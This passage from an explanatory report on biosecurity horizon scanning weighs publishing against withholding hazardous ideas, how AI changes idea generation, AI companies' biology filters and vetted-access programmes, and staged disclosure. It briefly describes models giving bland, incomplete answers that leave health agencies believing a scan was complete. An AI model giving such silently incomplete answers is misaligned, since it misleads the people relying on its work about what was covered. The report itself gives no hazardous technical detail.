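The case for openness is that many people can help once they know about a danger. Specialists can build defences, regulators can write rules, and critics can find mistakes, as they eventually did with the botulinum toxin. The case for restraint is that attackers can also read what is published, and publication can't be undone. On this view, a scanner who is unsure how dangerous an idea is should wait before publishing it. Lewis and colleagues agree that uncertainty usually calls for caution, because underestimating a catastrophic hazard is worse than overestimating it.

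The evidence on both sides comes from a few famous cases, which are not a fair sample. Ideas that are successfully kept secret never become case studies, because nobody outside hears of them. Attackers who benefit from disclosure seldom explain where they got the idea, so al-Qaeda's programme is an unusual example. The mirror life warning is not yet useful evidence for either side, because nobody could have built such an organism by the end of 2026, let alone misused one.

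The cases suggest that the choice should depend on who has to act. Thousands of scientists and funders needed to know about mirror life. By contrast, if someone finds a gap in the software that suppliers use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a few organisations can fix it and nobody else needs the details. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people in that position to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, and in particular not to make something dangerous to prove the gap exists.

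### What AI changes

AI makes it easier to produce many ideas. The 2020 bioengineering panel proposed 83 issues, while the World Economic Forum used language models to nominate more than 1,200 technologies. In a human panel, a specialist who thinks of something alarming can decide not to write it down. A person running a model may not know the field well enough to recognise which entries are sensitive, and may share the whole file before a specialist has read it.

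Using a model also creates a written record of the ideas it produces. A remark in a meeting can go unrecorded, but a model's answer may remain in the user's account, the provider's systems and any document that colleagues copy it into. Cross-checking a list with models from several companies is good practice for accuracy, but it gives each company a copy. A team can avoid giving providers a copy by running a model on its own computers, but then no provider is watching for misuse and the team has to supply its own controls.

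For now, AI's ideas may not be very new. In the backtest on AI research, the systems missed most of the early signals, and when researchers asked chatbots for risks, the chatbots mostly listed known ones. Such lists create attention hazards more than idea hazards. But AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, so horizon scanners shouldn't assume that its suggestions in biology will stay unoriginal.

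An AI system that draws on research from many fields might detect a danger like mirror life early. Glass told Ornes that chemists had not known how much progress biologists had made in building cells, and biologists had not known how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. After Esvelt spoke to Relman, the group spent almost three years checking the idea and briefing officials before publishing, but someone who reached a similar conclusion with a chatbot could post it the same day.

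Easier discovery also weakens the case for secrecy. On Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, withholding an idea protects people only if attackers would not find it themselves. If AI puts more ideas within reach of unskilled people, keeping a list private will delay attackers less, and building defences will matter more. The danger still depends on whether a lack of ideas is what holds attackers back. Most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed even though they had a clear task and the best AI models of the time.

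### Restrictions on biological questions

AI companies already block some requests about biology. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added software that checks questions and answers in real time and blocks a narrow range of material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time let it give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls provided equivalent protection. In August 2025, alongside GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a special access programme that let vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences use a less restricted model.

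These rules affect scanning because a health agency asking about neglected biological hazards may send almost the same request as an attacker. The agency can see an outright refusal, but if the model gives a bland answer that leaves out the serious possibilities, the agency may believe that its scan was complete. A team without vetted access should therefore record which subjects the model refused to discuss or treated vaguely, and give them to human specialists.

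There is little evidence on how often refusals delay defensive work. The laboratory trial is one example of safety research that needed an exception, because its organisers had to use the models with the filters off. Vetting can allow such exceptions, but it probably suits large institutions with lawyers and security staff better than a small agency that scans for a few weeks a year.

Government rules largely leave companies and scanners to manage this risk. The US government says its 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it is used to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on an official list of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects. A group of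 officials will monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

### Safeguards for a scan

The mirror life group's sequence is a useful model for a scan that finds something serious. A few specialists first try to refute the idea in private, then officials and funders hear about it, and the public hears last. Each stage gives someone a chance to find a mistake or prepare a response. But more people know about the idea after each stage, so the organisers should be ready to publish early if it leaks.

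A scan can also have a public part and a restricted one, as Britain's national risk assessments did. The new American policy uses a similar arrangement for research proposals. An independent body will review potentially dangerous experiments and publish its recommendations every year, leaving out details that could compromise security. Local committees, which assess the proposals first, must protect sensitive information, for example with non-disclosure agreements.

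The public part of a hazard scan could describe a broad area of concern and the action that officials should take, while a restricted annex contained the specific ideas and their ranking. This would give attackers less help, but fewer people could later grade the list. Secrecy could also let errors persist, such as the British assessments' references to a SARS plan that nobody could produce. Organisers who restrict an annex should therefore give some outside specialists access from the start and set a date for deciding whether the secrecy is still justified.
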